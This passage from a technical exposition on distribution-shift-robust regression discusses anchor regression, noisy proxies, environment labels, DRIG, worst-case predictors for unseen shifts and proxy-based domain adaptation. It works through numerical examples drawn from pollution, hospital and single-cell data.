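Oberst and colleagues ran a test on real air-pollution data. The dataset, which Chen (2016) published as *PM2.5 Data of Five Chinese Cities*, contains hourly concentrations of fine particles in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Chengdu and Shenyang from 2010 to 2015. It also contains weather records, including temperature, humidity, air pressure, wind and precipitation. For each city, the researchers held out each season in turn, which gave 20 scenarios in which the test season differed from the training seasons.

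Temperature served as the proxy for whatever changes with the seasons. The researchers created two noisy proxies, each with reliability 0.9, by adding independent noise to copies of the temperature readings. They chose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the training data and checking it on the rest.

In 11 of the 20 scenarios, cross-validation selected λ = 0, at which the untargeted methods are identical to least squares. The mean squared errors in the other nine were:

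| Method | Mean error over nine scenarios | Reduction from least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.537 | – |
| Untargeted proxy methods | 0.531 | 1.1% |
| Targeted methods | 0.525 to 0.529 | 1.5% to 2.2% |

The order agrees with the theory, but the gains are small, about as large as those of anchor regression in intensive care. The untargeted methods' gains would be even smaller over all 20 scenarios, averaging less than 0.003, because 11 of the differences are exactly zero. Nine scenarios from five cities are also too few to rank targeted methods whose mean errors differ by 0.004.

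The frequent choice of λ = 0 doesn't prove that protection was useless in those scenarios. Cross-validation can measure the benefit of robustness only for differences that occur within the training data. If winter is held out, the remaining months may contain no temperatures as low.

The targeted methods used the temperature statistics of the test season itself, which an analyst would not usually have. Least squares and the untargeted methods did not, so part of the difference between 0.531 and 0.525 comes from knowing the season's weather. Methods that learn from unlabelled deployment data would have been a closer comparison. For temperature, the advantage is partly realistic because climate records give a good idea of next winter's average. A hospital moving into a new district would find it much harder to forecast the answers to its questionnaire on access.

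The study is least informative about noisy proxies. At a reliability of 0.9, a single proxy for temperature leaves only 10% of a predictable bias uncorrected, and so 1% of that bias's contribution to the squared error. Using two proxies should therefore perform almost the same as using one.

The reliability of 0.9 accounts only for the noise that the researchers added. If temperature is itself an imperfect proxy for the shift variable, which might be how much fuel people burn for heating, both copies share its error. If temperature had a reliability of 0.5 for that variable, one copy would protect up to a mean square of 1 + 0.45λ. Two copies would protect up to 1 + 0.5λ, the same as the original temperature readings and far short of the 1 + λ that proxies with independent errors would give. A harder test would need a second measure with its own sources of error, such as records of fuel sales.

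## Environment labels as coarse proxies

Often the records contain not even a rough measured stand-in for the shift variable, such as distance or temperature, but only an environment label, such as the hospital, city or year each case comes from. The label is still a proxy, because if patients at one hospital have better access to care on average than patients at another, the label is informative about a patient's access. But it does not distinguish between patients at the same hospital, so anchor regression on the label gives no added protection against changes in how access varies within a hospital.

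### A penalty on group averages

To use a label in anchor regression, the analyst turns it into columns of zeros and ones, one for each group, and puts these in the place of A. The best linear prediction of the residual from such columns is the average residual in each group, so the penalty is

Σ w_g·(E[R | g])²

where w_g is the share of cases in group g. The penalty is large if predictions are systematically too high at one hospital and too low at another. With two groups and centred data, it equals w₁w₂ times the squared difference between the two average residuals, as Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues show in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026).

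Let m_g be the average of A in group g. Since R = qᵀA + e, the average residual in the group is qᵀm_g, provided that e averages zero in every group. The penalty is then qᵀΩq, with

Ω = Σ w_g·m_g·m_gᵀ

This is the between-group covariance of A. It is the same Ω as for any other single proxy, with the group average as the best guess of A, and the robustness set is again E[ννᵀ] ≤ E[AAᵀ] + λΩ. E[AAᵀ] is the sum of the between-group and within-group covariances, but λ multiplies only the between-group covariance.

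Suppose A has variance 1, and average access is 0.5 at one hospital and −0.5 at another of the same size. The variance between the hospitals is 0.25, and the variance within them is 0.75. With λ = 5, the limit on the mean square of the shift variable is 1 + 5·0.25 = 2.25, compared with 6 for anchor regression with A itself. In the example where X and Y are both A plus noise, this gives b = 0.692. If the mean square rises to 6, the error is 2.05, compared with 1.86 for anchor regression with A and 2.75 for least squares.

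Raising λ to 20 would restore the limit of 6, but an analyst would have to know the between-group share of the variance in A to work this out. An analyst can't determine that share from the records, for the same reason that they can't determine the reliability ρ of distance. The earlier lower bound on ρ does carry over when there are two groups and one shift variable. In that case, the between-group share is at least as large as the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on X and Y explains.

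Finer labels help in principle. Splitting each hospital into wards or districts turns some of the variation within the hospital into variation between its parts, which can only increase Ω.

### What the label must not predict

The derivation holds only if e has the same average in every group, so the label must be uncorrelated with the remaining noise. This fails if doctors refer the sickest patients to one of the hospitals for reasons unrelated to access. Suppose the noise in Y averages 0.25 at the first hospital and −0.25 at the second. The average residual at the first is then 0.5·(1 − b) + 0.25, which is zero at b = 1.5 instead of b = 1. A large penalty then makes the predictor robust to shifts in which access and referrals change together in the same proportion as between these two hospitals, but not to a change in access alone.

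If the noise varies more in some groups than in others, the guarantee still holds, but Londschien points out that the worst-case error is then based on the noise level averaged over all groups. A hospital with unusually noisy data can have an error above the bound even if its shift lies well inside the robustness set.

### Small groups weaken the penalty

In a sample, a group's average residual also contains chance variation. With n records in the group, its expected square is

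μ² + σ²/n

where μ is the true average residual and σ² is the variance of the residuals within the group. The second term rewards a predictor for having small residuals in general, which least squares does already, so it dilutes the part of the penalty that concerns shifts. For many groups of equal size n, taking expectations of the whole objective shows that a chosen penalty λ has the same effect as a penalty of

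λ·(n − 1)/(n + λ)

in unlimited data. As λ grows, this approaches n − 1, in line with Londschien's limit on the effective penalty.

The next table applies the formula to many hospitals, half with an average access of 0.5 and half with −0.5. The analyst sets λ = 20 to reach a limit of 6.

| Records per hospital | Effective λ | Limit on E[ν²] | Highest limit with any λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
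| 10 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 5.13 | 25.75 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.90 | 250.75 |

With ten records per hospital, no choice of penalty gives the intended protection, which is a reason against very fine labels. Splitting hospitals into smaller units increases Ω but reduces the effective λ, and if every record is its own group, the method is least squares.

Londschien suggests subtracting an estimate of the chance component, obtained by dividing the sample variance of the group's residuals by n − 1. The corrected objective is no longer convex in b, so minimizing it may give a local minimum that isn't global.

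### Using differences in variance

Hospitals can differ in ways that group averages don't capture. Suppose patients at a city hospital have very similar access to care, while a regional hospital serves both people who live next door and people who live hours away. If average access is the same at both, Ω is zero, and anchor regression with the hospital label is identical to least squares for any penalty.

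Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method that can use this difference, called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). It compares the groups' mean squared errors instead of their average residuals. One group serves as a reference, and with λ in place of the paper's γ = 1 + λ, the objective is

E[R²] + λ·(E[R²] − E₀[R²])

where E₀ is the average over the reference group. The second term is the amount by which the error over all groups exceeds the error in the reference group. At λ = 0 the method is least squares on the pooled data, and at λ = −1 it is least squares on the reference group alone.

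DRIG assumes that the reference group has the weakest shifts. Formally, if Z contains X and Y, the matrix E₀[ZZᵀ] must be no larger in any direction than the same matrix for any other group. An analyst can check this in the data. Shen and colleagues also prove the guarantee under a weaker condition, in which several groups with weak shifts together serve as the reference.

If the groups differ only in the distribution of A, the mean squared error in group g is E[e²] + qᵀE_g[AAᵀ]q. The noise cancels when one subtracts the reference group's error, and the robustness set becomes

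E[ννᵀ] ≤ E[AAᵀ] + λ·(E[AAᵀ] − E₀[AAᵀ])

Suppose the variance of access is 0.2 at the city hospital and 1.8 at the regional one, and the two hospitals have the same number of patients and the same average access. The overall variance is then 1, and DRIG with λ = 5 has a limit of 1 + 5·(1 − 0.2) = 5. In the example with one input, the coefficient b is 0.833 and the error at a mean square of 6 is 1.86, nearly the same as for anchor regression with A itself. Anchor regression with the label still has b = 0.5 and an error of 2.75.

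The choice of origin matters more for DRIG than for anchor regression. In the earlier example, average access is 0.5 at one hospital and −0.5 at the other, but both have a mean square of 1, so DRIG gives the same result as least squares. If the analyst instead measures every variable from its average at the reference hospital, the mean squares are 0.75 and 1.75. DRIG and anchor regression, run without an intercept, then have the same limit of 1.25 + 0.5λ around that hospital's average. For an unshifted reference group, Shen and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide when groups differ only in their averages, and show that DRIG's set is larger when variances differ too.

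A more serious problem is that DRIG doesn't separate changes in A from changes in noise. Suppose access to care has the same distribution at both hospitals, but the second hospital's laboratory measures the blood marker less precisely, so the noise in X has variance 0.5 at the first hospital and 1.5 at the second. DRIG with λ = 5 protects against an even noisier marker by lowering its coefficient to 0.222. That would be right if the next hospital had a worse laboratory, but if access to care shifts to a mean square of 6 instead, the error is 4.68, compared with 2.75 for least squares. The difference between the laboratories doesn't affect anchor regression, because it leaves the average residuals unchanged.

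The evidence for DRIG on real data is encouraging but selective. Shen and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in single human cells. The training data contained 11,485 untreated cells and ten groups of 100 to 500 cells in which experimenters had altered one of the ten genes. On 50 more groups, with other genes altered, DRIG had a lower worst-case error than anchor regression, and its results changed little once γ exceeded 5. However, the researchers had picked these 50 from hundreds of groups because least squares on the untreated cells did worst on them, which favours any robust method.

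Berarducci and colleagues used the same cells without that selection. Their method, causal regularization, also compares second moments between two groups but needs no reference group. Where the difference between the two groups' input matrices is negative in some direction, they replace it with its absolute value. They trained on the untreated cells and 1,120 treated ones, then tested on 417 new groups. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of the new groups, mostly by small margins. When they trained on only 100 cells from each training group, least squares had the lower error in 23%, and causal regularization considerably reduced some of the largest errors. Robust training may therefore be more useful when training data are scarce than when there are many new groups with mostly mild shifts.

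### Rare groups with large shifts

The matrix Ω is an average over groups, so a few hospitals with extreme values of A contribute little to it. CVaR anchor regression, the tail-average method from the previous section, gives these hospitals more weight. Its objective is the average within-group variance of the residuals plus γ times the mean of (E[R | g])² over the worst fraction α of the cases.

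Londschien proves that its robustness set contains the anchor regression set with the same γ and lies inside the anchor regression set with γ/α. When α is no larger than the share of the smallest group, the robustness set consists of all mixtures of the groups' shifts and their mirror images, scaled by √γ. The diamond described earlier is an example of this case.

We can see the benefit in the earlier example with access to care A₁ and diet A₂, where X₁ = A₁ + noise, X₂ = A₂ + noise and Y = A₁ + A₂ + noise. Suppose 90% of patients attend hospitals where access is 1 or −1 and diet is 0, while 10% attend hospitals where access is 0 and diet is 3 or −3. These shifts come from Londschien's example. Here, access and diet are constant within each hospital, and every noise term has variance 1.

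| Method | b₁, b₂ | Error at common hospitals | Error at rare hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.474, 0.474 | 1.73 | 3.94 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 4 | 0.818, 0.818 | 2.37 | 2.64 |
| Anchor regression, λ = 9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 2.63 | 2.71 |
| Tail average, α = 0.1, γ = 1 | 0.368, 0.789 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

Anchor regression has to treat the two inputs alike, because the average squared shift is 0.9 in both directions. Its lowest error at the rare hospitals is 2.64, at λ = 4. The tail average has lower error at both kinds of hospital because it can rely heavily on X₂ without also relying heavily on X₁. With only one shift variable, this advantage would disappear, since taking the worst groups would only rescale the penalty.

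Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), a better-known way to protect the worst-off groups, minimizes the largest mean squared error of any group. If the noise differs between groups, group DRO concentrates on the noisiest one, where little improvement may be possible. Londschien simulated three environments, one with noisier inputs and another with a shifted mean. A method that minimized the average error of the worst groups did worse than ordinary anchor regression because it gave the noisy environment too much weight. CVaR anchor regression avoids this by applying the tail average only to the squared average residuals.

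Noise in a sample can still affect which groups fall in the worst fraction. The chance component σ²/n is largest in small or noisy groups, so the worst fraction may include groups whose true average residual is close to zero. In Londschien's simulations, a smaller α lowered the median and 90th-percentile errors once there were about 1,000 training records, but in one of the three settings it could raise the error in smaller samples. His taxi data had about 23,000 trips per pickup zone, which was enough for the linear model. To train a neural network, however, he computed the penalty from batches with only 32 trips per zone, so he had to subtract the chance component.

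### Hospital databases as labels

Londschien and colleagues used the database that a record came from as the main label in their intensive-care study. They treated six of the nine databases as the core of the study, and for each of the six they trained a model on the other five. The remaining three were a children's hospital, a database of patients with suspected infections, and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records. These differed most from ordinary adult units, so the researchers did not train on them in this part of the study. They held out 15% of the patients in every database for testing.

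The models predicted four outcomes, each from 100 to 200 inputs: creatinine a day ahead, lactate (a blood measure that rises when tissues lack oxygen) four hours ahead, circulatory failure within eight hours and acute kidney injury within 48 hours. For creatinine, adding the anchor penalty to boosted trees lowered the squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% at the children's hospital, similar to the linear model's gains. For kidney injury, the penalty raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the model picks out rare positive cases, by about 1% on some databases and about 4% at the children's hospital. The penalty didn't help on every database or task.

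These figures assume a well-chosen λ. They are still more convincing than the single-cell results, because the researchers chose which databases to count as unusual based on the kinds of patients and data they contained, not on the models' errors.

The study also compared several labels for predicting lactate. One combined the database with the hospital ward, type of admission, insurance and year. Another was the patient's identity, the finest label available. The core databases contain about eight lactate records per patient, so by the formula for small groups this label couldn't have the effect of a λ much above 7. Records of the same patient also share noise unrelated to hospitals, and the penalty treats this noise as a shift.

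Every label the researchers tried could lower the linear model's error on the Salzburg database, at the children's hospital and at the Chicago hospitals. Even diagnosis codes could, though staff usually assign them at the end of a stay. The codes depend on the course of the illness, so they violate the assumption that nothing in the model causes A. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates some violations. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but the worst-case guarantee doesn't cover such a label, and the results could differ for another disease or hospital system.

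A modest amount of local data can improve accuracy more than any choice of environment label. For most of the core databases, a boosted model trained elsewhere was about as accurate as one trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, it was only as accurate as one trained on about 100. When local records were limited, refitting the outside model on them improved it. Once a hospital had roughly 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own, the outside data usually added nothing.

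### Labels rarely identify causal coefficients

With a valid instrument that moves all the inputs, anchor regression approaches the causal coefficients as the penalty λ grows. With an environment label, it can converge to other values, as it did in a simulation by Berarducci and colleagues. In their model, X₁ causes Y with a coefficient of 1, and Y affects X₂, so the causal coefficients for predicting Y are 1 and 0. The first environment adds a shift with mean 3 to X₁, and the second adds a shift with mean 1 to X₂. A label with two groups only requires the average residuals to be equal, and that single restriction can't determine two coefficients.

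For instance, if X₂ equals Y plus noise and its own shift, the average residuals are equal whenever

b₁ = 1 − (2/3)·b₂

The causal coefficients satisfy this equation, but so do infinitely many other pairs. Anchor regression selects the pair with the smallest error. That pair is b₁ = 0.75 and b₂ = 0.375 when the environments are of equal size, the data are centred, and every shift and noise term has variance 1.

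This need not be a fault for prediction, because X₂ carries information about Y and the predictor's average residual stays the same if the next environment differs from the first along the line joining the two training environments. If only X₂ shifts, the average residual changes by 0.375 per unit of shift, while the causal predictor's average residual does not change.

Causal regularization did approach the causal coefficients in this simulation, because differences in second moments impose more restrictions than differences in averages. But it requires that the environments not act on the outcome directly. In another simulation, where the second environment also shifted Y, the method converged to 0.44 and −0.92 instead of the causal coefficients, which were again 1 and 0. Hospital labels will often violate this requirement, since access to care affects the severity of a disease as well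 as the marker.

The number of groups limits how useful a label is, even when each group is very large. With centred data, k groups impose at most k − 1 restrictions on the average residuals. The averages of the six core databases in the intensive-care study can differ in at most five directions, but the study's models had 100 to 200 coefficients.

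## Shifts in directions that no proxy records

Anchor regression on hospital labels adds protection only along the directions in which the hospitals' averages differ. The next hospital may differ in other directions. An analyst's options for handling those shifts depend on whether the relevant part of the shift variable varied at all in the training data.

### Noisy, unmeasured and constant components

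Suppose A has three components of different kinds:

- Access to care varies among the training patients, and distance is a noisy proxy for it. If access has variance 1, a penalty λ raises the limit on its mean square to 1 + λρ.
- Diet also varies, but it is unrelated to access and no proxy depends on it. The limit on its mean square stays at its training value, whatever λ is.
- A new drug lowers the blood marker, but no training patient received it. The training data don't determine how the drug would affect the prediction error.

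More proxies can help with access and diet but not with the drug, because a proxy for something constant contains only noise.

For diet, as Oberst and colleagues note, the guarantee covers no more shifts than that of least squares. Outside that range, the error can be much higher than the error of least squares. For example, let

X = A₁ + A₂ + noise and Y = A₁ + noise

where A₁ is access, A₂ is diet and all variances are 1. Suppose the analyst records access exactly but has no information on diet.

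| Predictor | b | Training error | Error if access has mean square 6 | Error if diet has mean square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.333 | 1.67 | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Anchor regression on access, λ = 5 | 0.75 | 2.19 | 2.5 | 5 |

The penalty raises the weight on X to cancel the effect of access, which makes the prediction more sensitive to diet. The guaranteed maximum of 2.5 is correct, but only while the mean square of diet stays at or below 1.

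Methods that compare environments have the same limitation. In causal regularization, second moments in the robustness set can grow only in directions where the two training environments differ. In other directions, they can't exceed the average of the two environments. Berarducci and colleagues point out that environments naturally match in some directions when interventions affect only some of the inputs.

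Yang and colleagues create synthetic environments by reweighting the training cases according to their predicted values, so they don't need real ones. Adding their penalty to DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most of their tests on single-cell data. But reweighting leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged, so it can't imitate the effect of a drug that changes the relation between the marker and the disease.

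Testing on held-out patients from the training hospitals won't reveal the problem either. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) similarly argue in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that unobserved variables can bias both the training and the evaluation of a language model under a shift.

### The worst case over all models that fit the data

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, propose a criterion for shifts like the drug. They take the largest error over all permitted shifts and also over all causal models that fit the training data. Their model is

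X = A + η and Y = αᵀX + ξ

where A has as many components as X, and α contains the causal effects of the inputs on Y. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated because of hidden confounders. One training environment serves as an unshifted reference, with A = 0.

In this model, A changes the outcome Y only through the inputs and can't act directly on the hidden variables. The model therefore excludes access to care, which affects severity directly. It includes the drug if the drug affects the disease only by lowering the marker.

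This restriction makes part of α identifiable. Compared with the reference, a shifted environment adds E[AAᵀ] to E[XXᵀ] and E[AAᵀ]α to E[XY]. The data therefore determine α only along the directions in which A varied. If A also acted on Y, the change in E[XY] would contain another unknown term.

Now suppose the drug changes the marker by an amount whose mean square is γ′. Each unit of change in the marker changes severity by α and the prediction by b, so the drug adds γ′(α − b)² to the mean squared error. The training correlation between marker and severity might be entirely causal or come entirely from hidden confounders. Every value of α fits the data, and without a limit on α the worst-case error is infinite. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the length of the vector α is at most a constant C.

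If the new shifts stay within the directions seen in training, the anchor regression objective still equals the worst-case error, even though α is only partly known. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026) likewise show that nonlinear models can generalize to some shifts when the causal function isn't identifiable.

### Why the best predictor can ignore an unseen direction

For the rest of this section, R is not the residual but a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. They span the unseen directions, in which A may vary at deployment but never varied in training. The length ‖Rᵀb‖ measures how much weight the predictor puts on these directions. Let α_S be the part of α that the training data determine, and let M be the average of E[AAᵀ] over the training environments. The worst-case error is then

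E[(Y − bᵀX)²] + λ(b − α_S)ᵀM(b − α_S) + γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)²

with C_ker = √(C² − ‖α_S‖²), which is the greatest possible length of the unknown part of α. If the environments differ only in their averages, the first two terms are the anchor regression objective. The last term is the cost of unseen shifts whose mean square is at most γ′ in any direction. It contains a sum because the worst α that fits the data points the opposite way from the predictor's weights.

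Let C = 2, ‖α_S‖ = 1 and γ′ = 1, so that C_ker = √3 ≈ 1.73. A predictor that ignores the unseen direction has an extra loss of 1.73² = 3.0. A predictor that puts weight 0.5 on it has an extra loss of 2.23² ≈ 5.0, because in the worst case a shift that raises the input by 1 lowers the outcome by 1.73 while raising the prediction by 0.5.

Using the direction also improves ordinary accuracy, which has to be weighed against the harm. Suppose the unseen direction is a single input X₂ that has variance 1, has covariance 0.5 with Y, and is uncorrelated with the other inputs. Least squares gives it a weight of 0.5, which lowers the training error by 0.25. Errors in the next table are differences from the training error of a predictor that ignores X₂.

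| γ′ | Worst case with weight 0.5 | Worst case with weight 0 | Best weight | Worst case with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4.73 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The best weight reaches exactly zero at γ′ = 0.5/1.73 ≈ 0.29. Multiplying out the last term of the formula gives a part 2γ′C_ker‖Rᵀb‖, which grows in proportion to the weight however small the weight is. The gain in accuracy from a small weight is also proportional to it. Once γ′C_ker exceeds the covariance of X₂ with Y, even a tiny weight costs more than it gains. (The general threshold that Kostin and colleagues derive is only a sufficient condition, and here it gives 0.58.)

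They describe this as abstaining from prediction in the unseen directions. The predictor still uses everything else. Its worst-case error keeps growing with γ′ at the rate C_ker², and no linear predictor can achieve a lower rate. The worst-case errors of anchor regression and least squares grow faster whenever these methods put weight on an unseen direction. For very small unseen shifts, anchor regression is almost optimal, because the loss from keeping its weights is of order γ′².

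### Simulations and the gene experiment

Kostin and colleagues simulated 15 inputs in one reference environment and six others where the inputs' averages had moved in random directions. Six of the 15 directions were therefore identifiable. They chose the unidentified part of α to be as harmful as possible.

When the test shifts stayed within the six known directions, the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case predictor levelled off as the shifts grew, while the error of least squares rose steadily. Adding shifts in two new directions made all the errors rise in proportion to γ′. The worst-case predictor's error rose much more slowly than those of least squares and anchor regression, and stayed close to the theoretical minimum. This confirms the formula under favourable conditions, since the worst-case predictor used the true γ′.

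The test on real data used single cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. Each of 28 genes served as the outcome, with the three genes most strongly correlated with it as inputs. Every outcome had three training sets, one for each input gene. Each set contained 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which that input gene was suppressed. The test sets mixed new cells with the same gene suppressed and cells with one of the other two input genes suppressed. Cells of the second kind, whose shifts were absent from the training set, made up 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test set.

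With no unseen shifts, anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors. When 33%, 67% or 100% of the shifts were unseen, the worst-case predictor did best, followed by least squares, and then by anchor regression and DRIG. The larger the unseen share, the further these two methods fell behind the worst-case predictor. Stronger shifts also raised the errors of anchor regression and DRIG considerably but hardly affected the worst-case predictor.

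Anchor regression can do worse than least squares here, as a small example shows. Suppose two input genes each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome, and their correlation with each other is 0.5. Least squares gives each gene a weight of about 0.4. If the training shifts show that the first gene has no causal effect, a large penalty moves its weight to 0 and raises the second gene's weight to 0.6. The predictor then relies more on the gene that did not shift in the training data.

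The experiment is weaker evidence for the exact form of the new term. The researchers set γ = 1 + λ = 50 and C_ker = 1 for the worst-case predictor. With γ′ also at 50, an unseen gene would need a covariance of roughly 50 with the outcome to receive any weight. That is implausible when the test errors were around 0.5 or less, so the predictor probably gave no weight to either of the other genes in any training set. A regression on the suppressed gene alone would have been a useful comparison, because it might have done nearly as well.

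The methods also covered different ranges along the seen direction. Only 20 of about 10,700 training cells were shifted, so if every cell counts equally, anchor regression with γ = 50 covers only shifts whose mean square is at most about 9% of the squared average shift in those 20 cells. The worst-case predictor used a fixed range in every direction.

### The assumed bound

The analyst has to assume a value for C and can't estimate it from the training data, which contain no information about the part of α that C limits. C also depends on the units of the inputs, so the analyst should at least put them on a common scale before choosing C.

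The choice of C strongly affects the stated worst-case error but often doesn't change the predictor. In the example with γ′ = 1, doubling C to 4 raises the penalty for unseen shifts from 3 to 15, but the best weight on X₂ stays at zero. Once γ′ is above the threshold, the formula for the best predictor doesn't contain C. An analyst who expects large unseen shifts can therefore use that predictor without knowing C precisely, but shouldn't quote its worst-case error as a guarantee.

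The symmetry of the assumption is more questionable. A bound on length allows positive and negative effects equally, which is why ignoring the unseen direction is optimal. Suppose a doctor is sure that X₂ doesn't reduce the severity of the disease. Its effect then lies between 0 and 1.73, and for γ′ = 1 the best weight is the midpoint, 0.87. The worst-case error falls from 3 to 0.63 on the scale of the table. Knowing the sign of an effect can help much more than a tighter C, and it can justify relying on an input more than least squares does.

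Knowledge of the causal structure can also replace a numerical bound. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) start from a diagram that shows which variables affect others and which mechanisms may differ in the new place. They compute the largest error over all causal models that agree with the diagram and the data. Their outcomes are categories, so the error rate can't exceed 100% and the worst case is always finite.

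One of their examples compares three classifiers on two training populations and a new one. The first uses the causes of the outcome and an unstable variable, and its error is 1% and 4% in training but 49% in the new population. The second uses only the causes, and its error is 20% in all three populations. The third uses only an effect of the outcome, and its error is 3% and 5% in training and 4% in the new population. It does well because the mechanism that produces this effect stays the same. A diagram that marks the mechanism as stable would justify using the effect as a predictor, but a mistake in the diagram would invalidate the bound.

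Even without C or a diagram, an analyst can estimate which directions the training environments cover. If the new hospital can supply inputs without outcomes, the analyst can compare their averages and covariances with those of the reference to check whether the shift extends outside these directions, although small differences may be due to chance. The analyst can also compute ‖Rᵀb‖ for any fitted model. If two models have the same worst-case error for the seen shifts, the one with the smaller ‖Rᵀb‖ is safer for every value of C.

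The most direct remedy is to collect data from new environments, but Kostin and colleagues note that protecting against arbitrary shifts requires roughly as many environments as there are inputs. They suggest using the worst-case calculation to choose the next experiment, so that it covers the direction in which the current predictor is most vulnerable. The hospital, for example, could obtain records from a place that already gives the drug.

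## Adapting to a shifted hidden confounder through proxies

A hospital about to adopt the model can often supply its patients' blood markers and distances to a clinic before it knows their outcomes. Anchor regression can't use these records because it fixes one predictor in advance and limits its worst-case error. Adaptation methods compute the best predictor for that hospital once its data are available. They don't require a linear model or a limit on the size of the shift, and they estimate what targeted anchor regression requires the analyst to forecast. But analysts must repeat the calculation for every new hospital and whenever a hospital's population changes.

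### When only the hidden confounder changes

These methods rely on the latent-shift assumption, which formalizes the confounder shift in the hospital example. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) introduced this assumption. Only the distribution of a hidden confounder U, such as access to care, differs between the source domains, where outcomes are recorded, and the target domain, where they are not. Among patients with the same value of U, the inputs X, the outcome Y and the proxy W have the same joint distribution in every domain.

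Most adaptation methods assume either that the distribution of Y given X stays the same (covariate shift) or that the distribution of X given Y does (label shift). If U influences both X and Y, a change in U generally alters both distributions.

Adapting would be fairly easy if the source hospital had recorded U as a set of categories. With p for the source and q for the target,

q(Y|x) ∝ Σ_u p(Y|x,u)·p(u|x)·q(u)/p(u)

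The analyst makes a separate prediction for each level of access and reweights these predictions to match the new population. The only quantity that the source data don't contain is the ratio q(u)/p(u), and the target's inputs are enough to work it out, because

q(x)/p(x) = Σ_u p(u|x)·q(u)/p(u)

Suppose half of the source patients have a high marker, and 80% of them and 20% of the others have poor access. At the target hospital, 65% have a high marker. The two equations are then 0.8·r₁ + 0.2·r₀ = 1.3 and 0.2·r₁ + 0.8·r₀ = 0.7, where r₁ is the ratio for poor access and r₀ the ratio for good access. Solving them gives r₁ = 1.5 and r₀ = 0.5, so the share of patients with poor access has risen from 50% to 75%.

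Every value of U that occurs in the target must also occur in the source, since reweighting can't create kinds of patients the source never had. The harder problem is that nobody recorded U, so p(Y|x,u) and p(u|x) are unknown.

### A bridge from the proxy to the outcome

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating anything about U. They look for a bridge function h(x,w) that satisfies

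E[Y|x] = Σ_w h(x,w)·P(w|x)

in every domain, with E[Y|x] and P(w|x) taken from that domain. The analyst solves for h in the source domains and then inserts the target's P(w|x), which requires inputs and proxies but no outcomes.

The same h works everywhere if, for each value of U, it averages to the expected outcome:

E[Y|x,u] = Σ_w h(x,w)·P(w|u)

Under a latent shift, neither side of this equation changes between domains. Averaging it over U with a domain's own weights gives that domain's bridge equation. This step requires that W depend on the inputs and the domain only through U. A free bus that lets people live farther from the clinic would violate this requirement.

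Take patients with one fixed marker level x, and let W = 1 if a patient lives far from a clinic. At the first hospital 40% of these patients live far away and their mean severity is 2.0. At the second, 70% live far away and the mean is 3.5. The bridge equations are

- 0.6·h(x,0) + 0.4·h(x,1) = 2.0
- 0.3·h(x,0) + 0.7·h(x,1) = 3.5

The solution is h(x,0) = 0 and h(x,1) = 5. At a third hospital where 60% of such patients live far away, their predicted mean severity is 0.4·0 + 0.6·5 = 3.0.

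These values of h are not the mean severities of patients who live near and far. They depend on how noisy distance is as a proxy, which the data don't determine. The next table shows three models with a binary U (1 means poor access) that all fit the data from the two source hospitals exactly.

| P(W=1) if U = 0 | P(W=1) if U = 1 | Mean severity if U = 0 | Mean severity if U = 1 | Share with U = 1 at the third hospital | Mean severity there |
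|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.625 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 0.667 | 3.0 |

The models differ in what they imply about U but give the same prediction. With a single proxy and no second domain, such a difference made the worst-case error impossible to determine. Here the domain serves as a second proxy. The difference h(x,1) − h(x,0) is the difference in mean severity divided by the difference in the share living far away, 1.5/0.3 = 5. This is an instrumental-variable slope with the hospital as the instrument.

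A regression of severity on distance within the first hospital gives a diluted slope instead. In the table's last model, if distance has no effect of its own, mean severity in the first hospital is 1.33 for patients who live near and 3 for those who live far away. Weighting these means by the third hospital's shares of near and far patients gives 2.33, well short of 3.0. Tsai and colleagues note more generally that the ordinary regression E[Y|x,w] solves the bridge equation in any one domain but changes when the distribution of U changes.

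The method fails if distance is unrelated to access. The share living far away would then be the same at both hospitals, say 0.5, and no h could average to 2.0 at one and 3.5 at the other. The method also fails if the two source hospitals have the same distribution of U. Both hospitals then give the same equation, 0.6·h(x,0) + 0.4·h(x,1) = 2.0. The pairs (0, 5) and (2, 2) both solve it, but they give different predictions for the third hospital, 3.0 and 2.0.

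Sources that differ only slightly are nearly as bad. Suppose 45% of the second hospital's patients live far away and their mean severity is 2.25. With unlimited data, h is unchanged, but an error of 0.1 in that mean would move the prediction for the third hospital by 0.4, compared with 0.07 under the original share of 70%.

### Completeness and the number of source domains

For variables with many values, the completeness condition rules out such failures. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) defines completeness for a related causal problem as the requirement that no nonzero function of U has a conditional mean of zero at every value of the relevant proxy. Guaranteeing that a bridge exists requires separate technical conditions.

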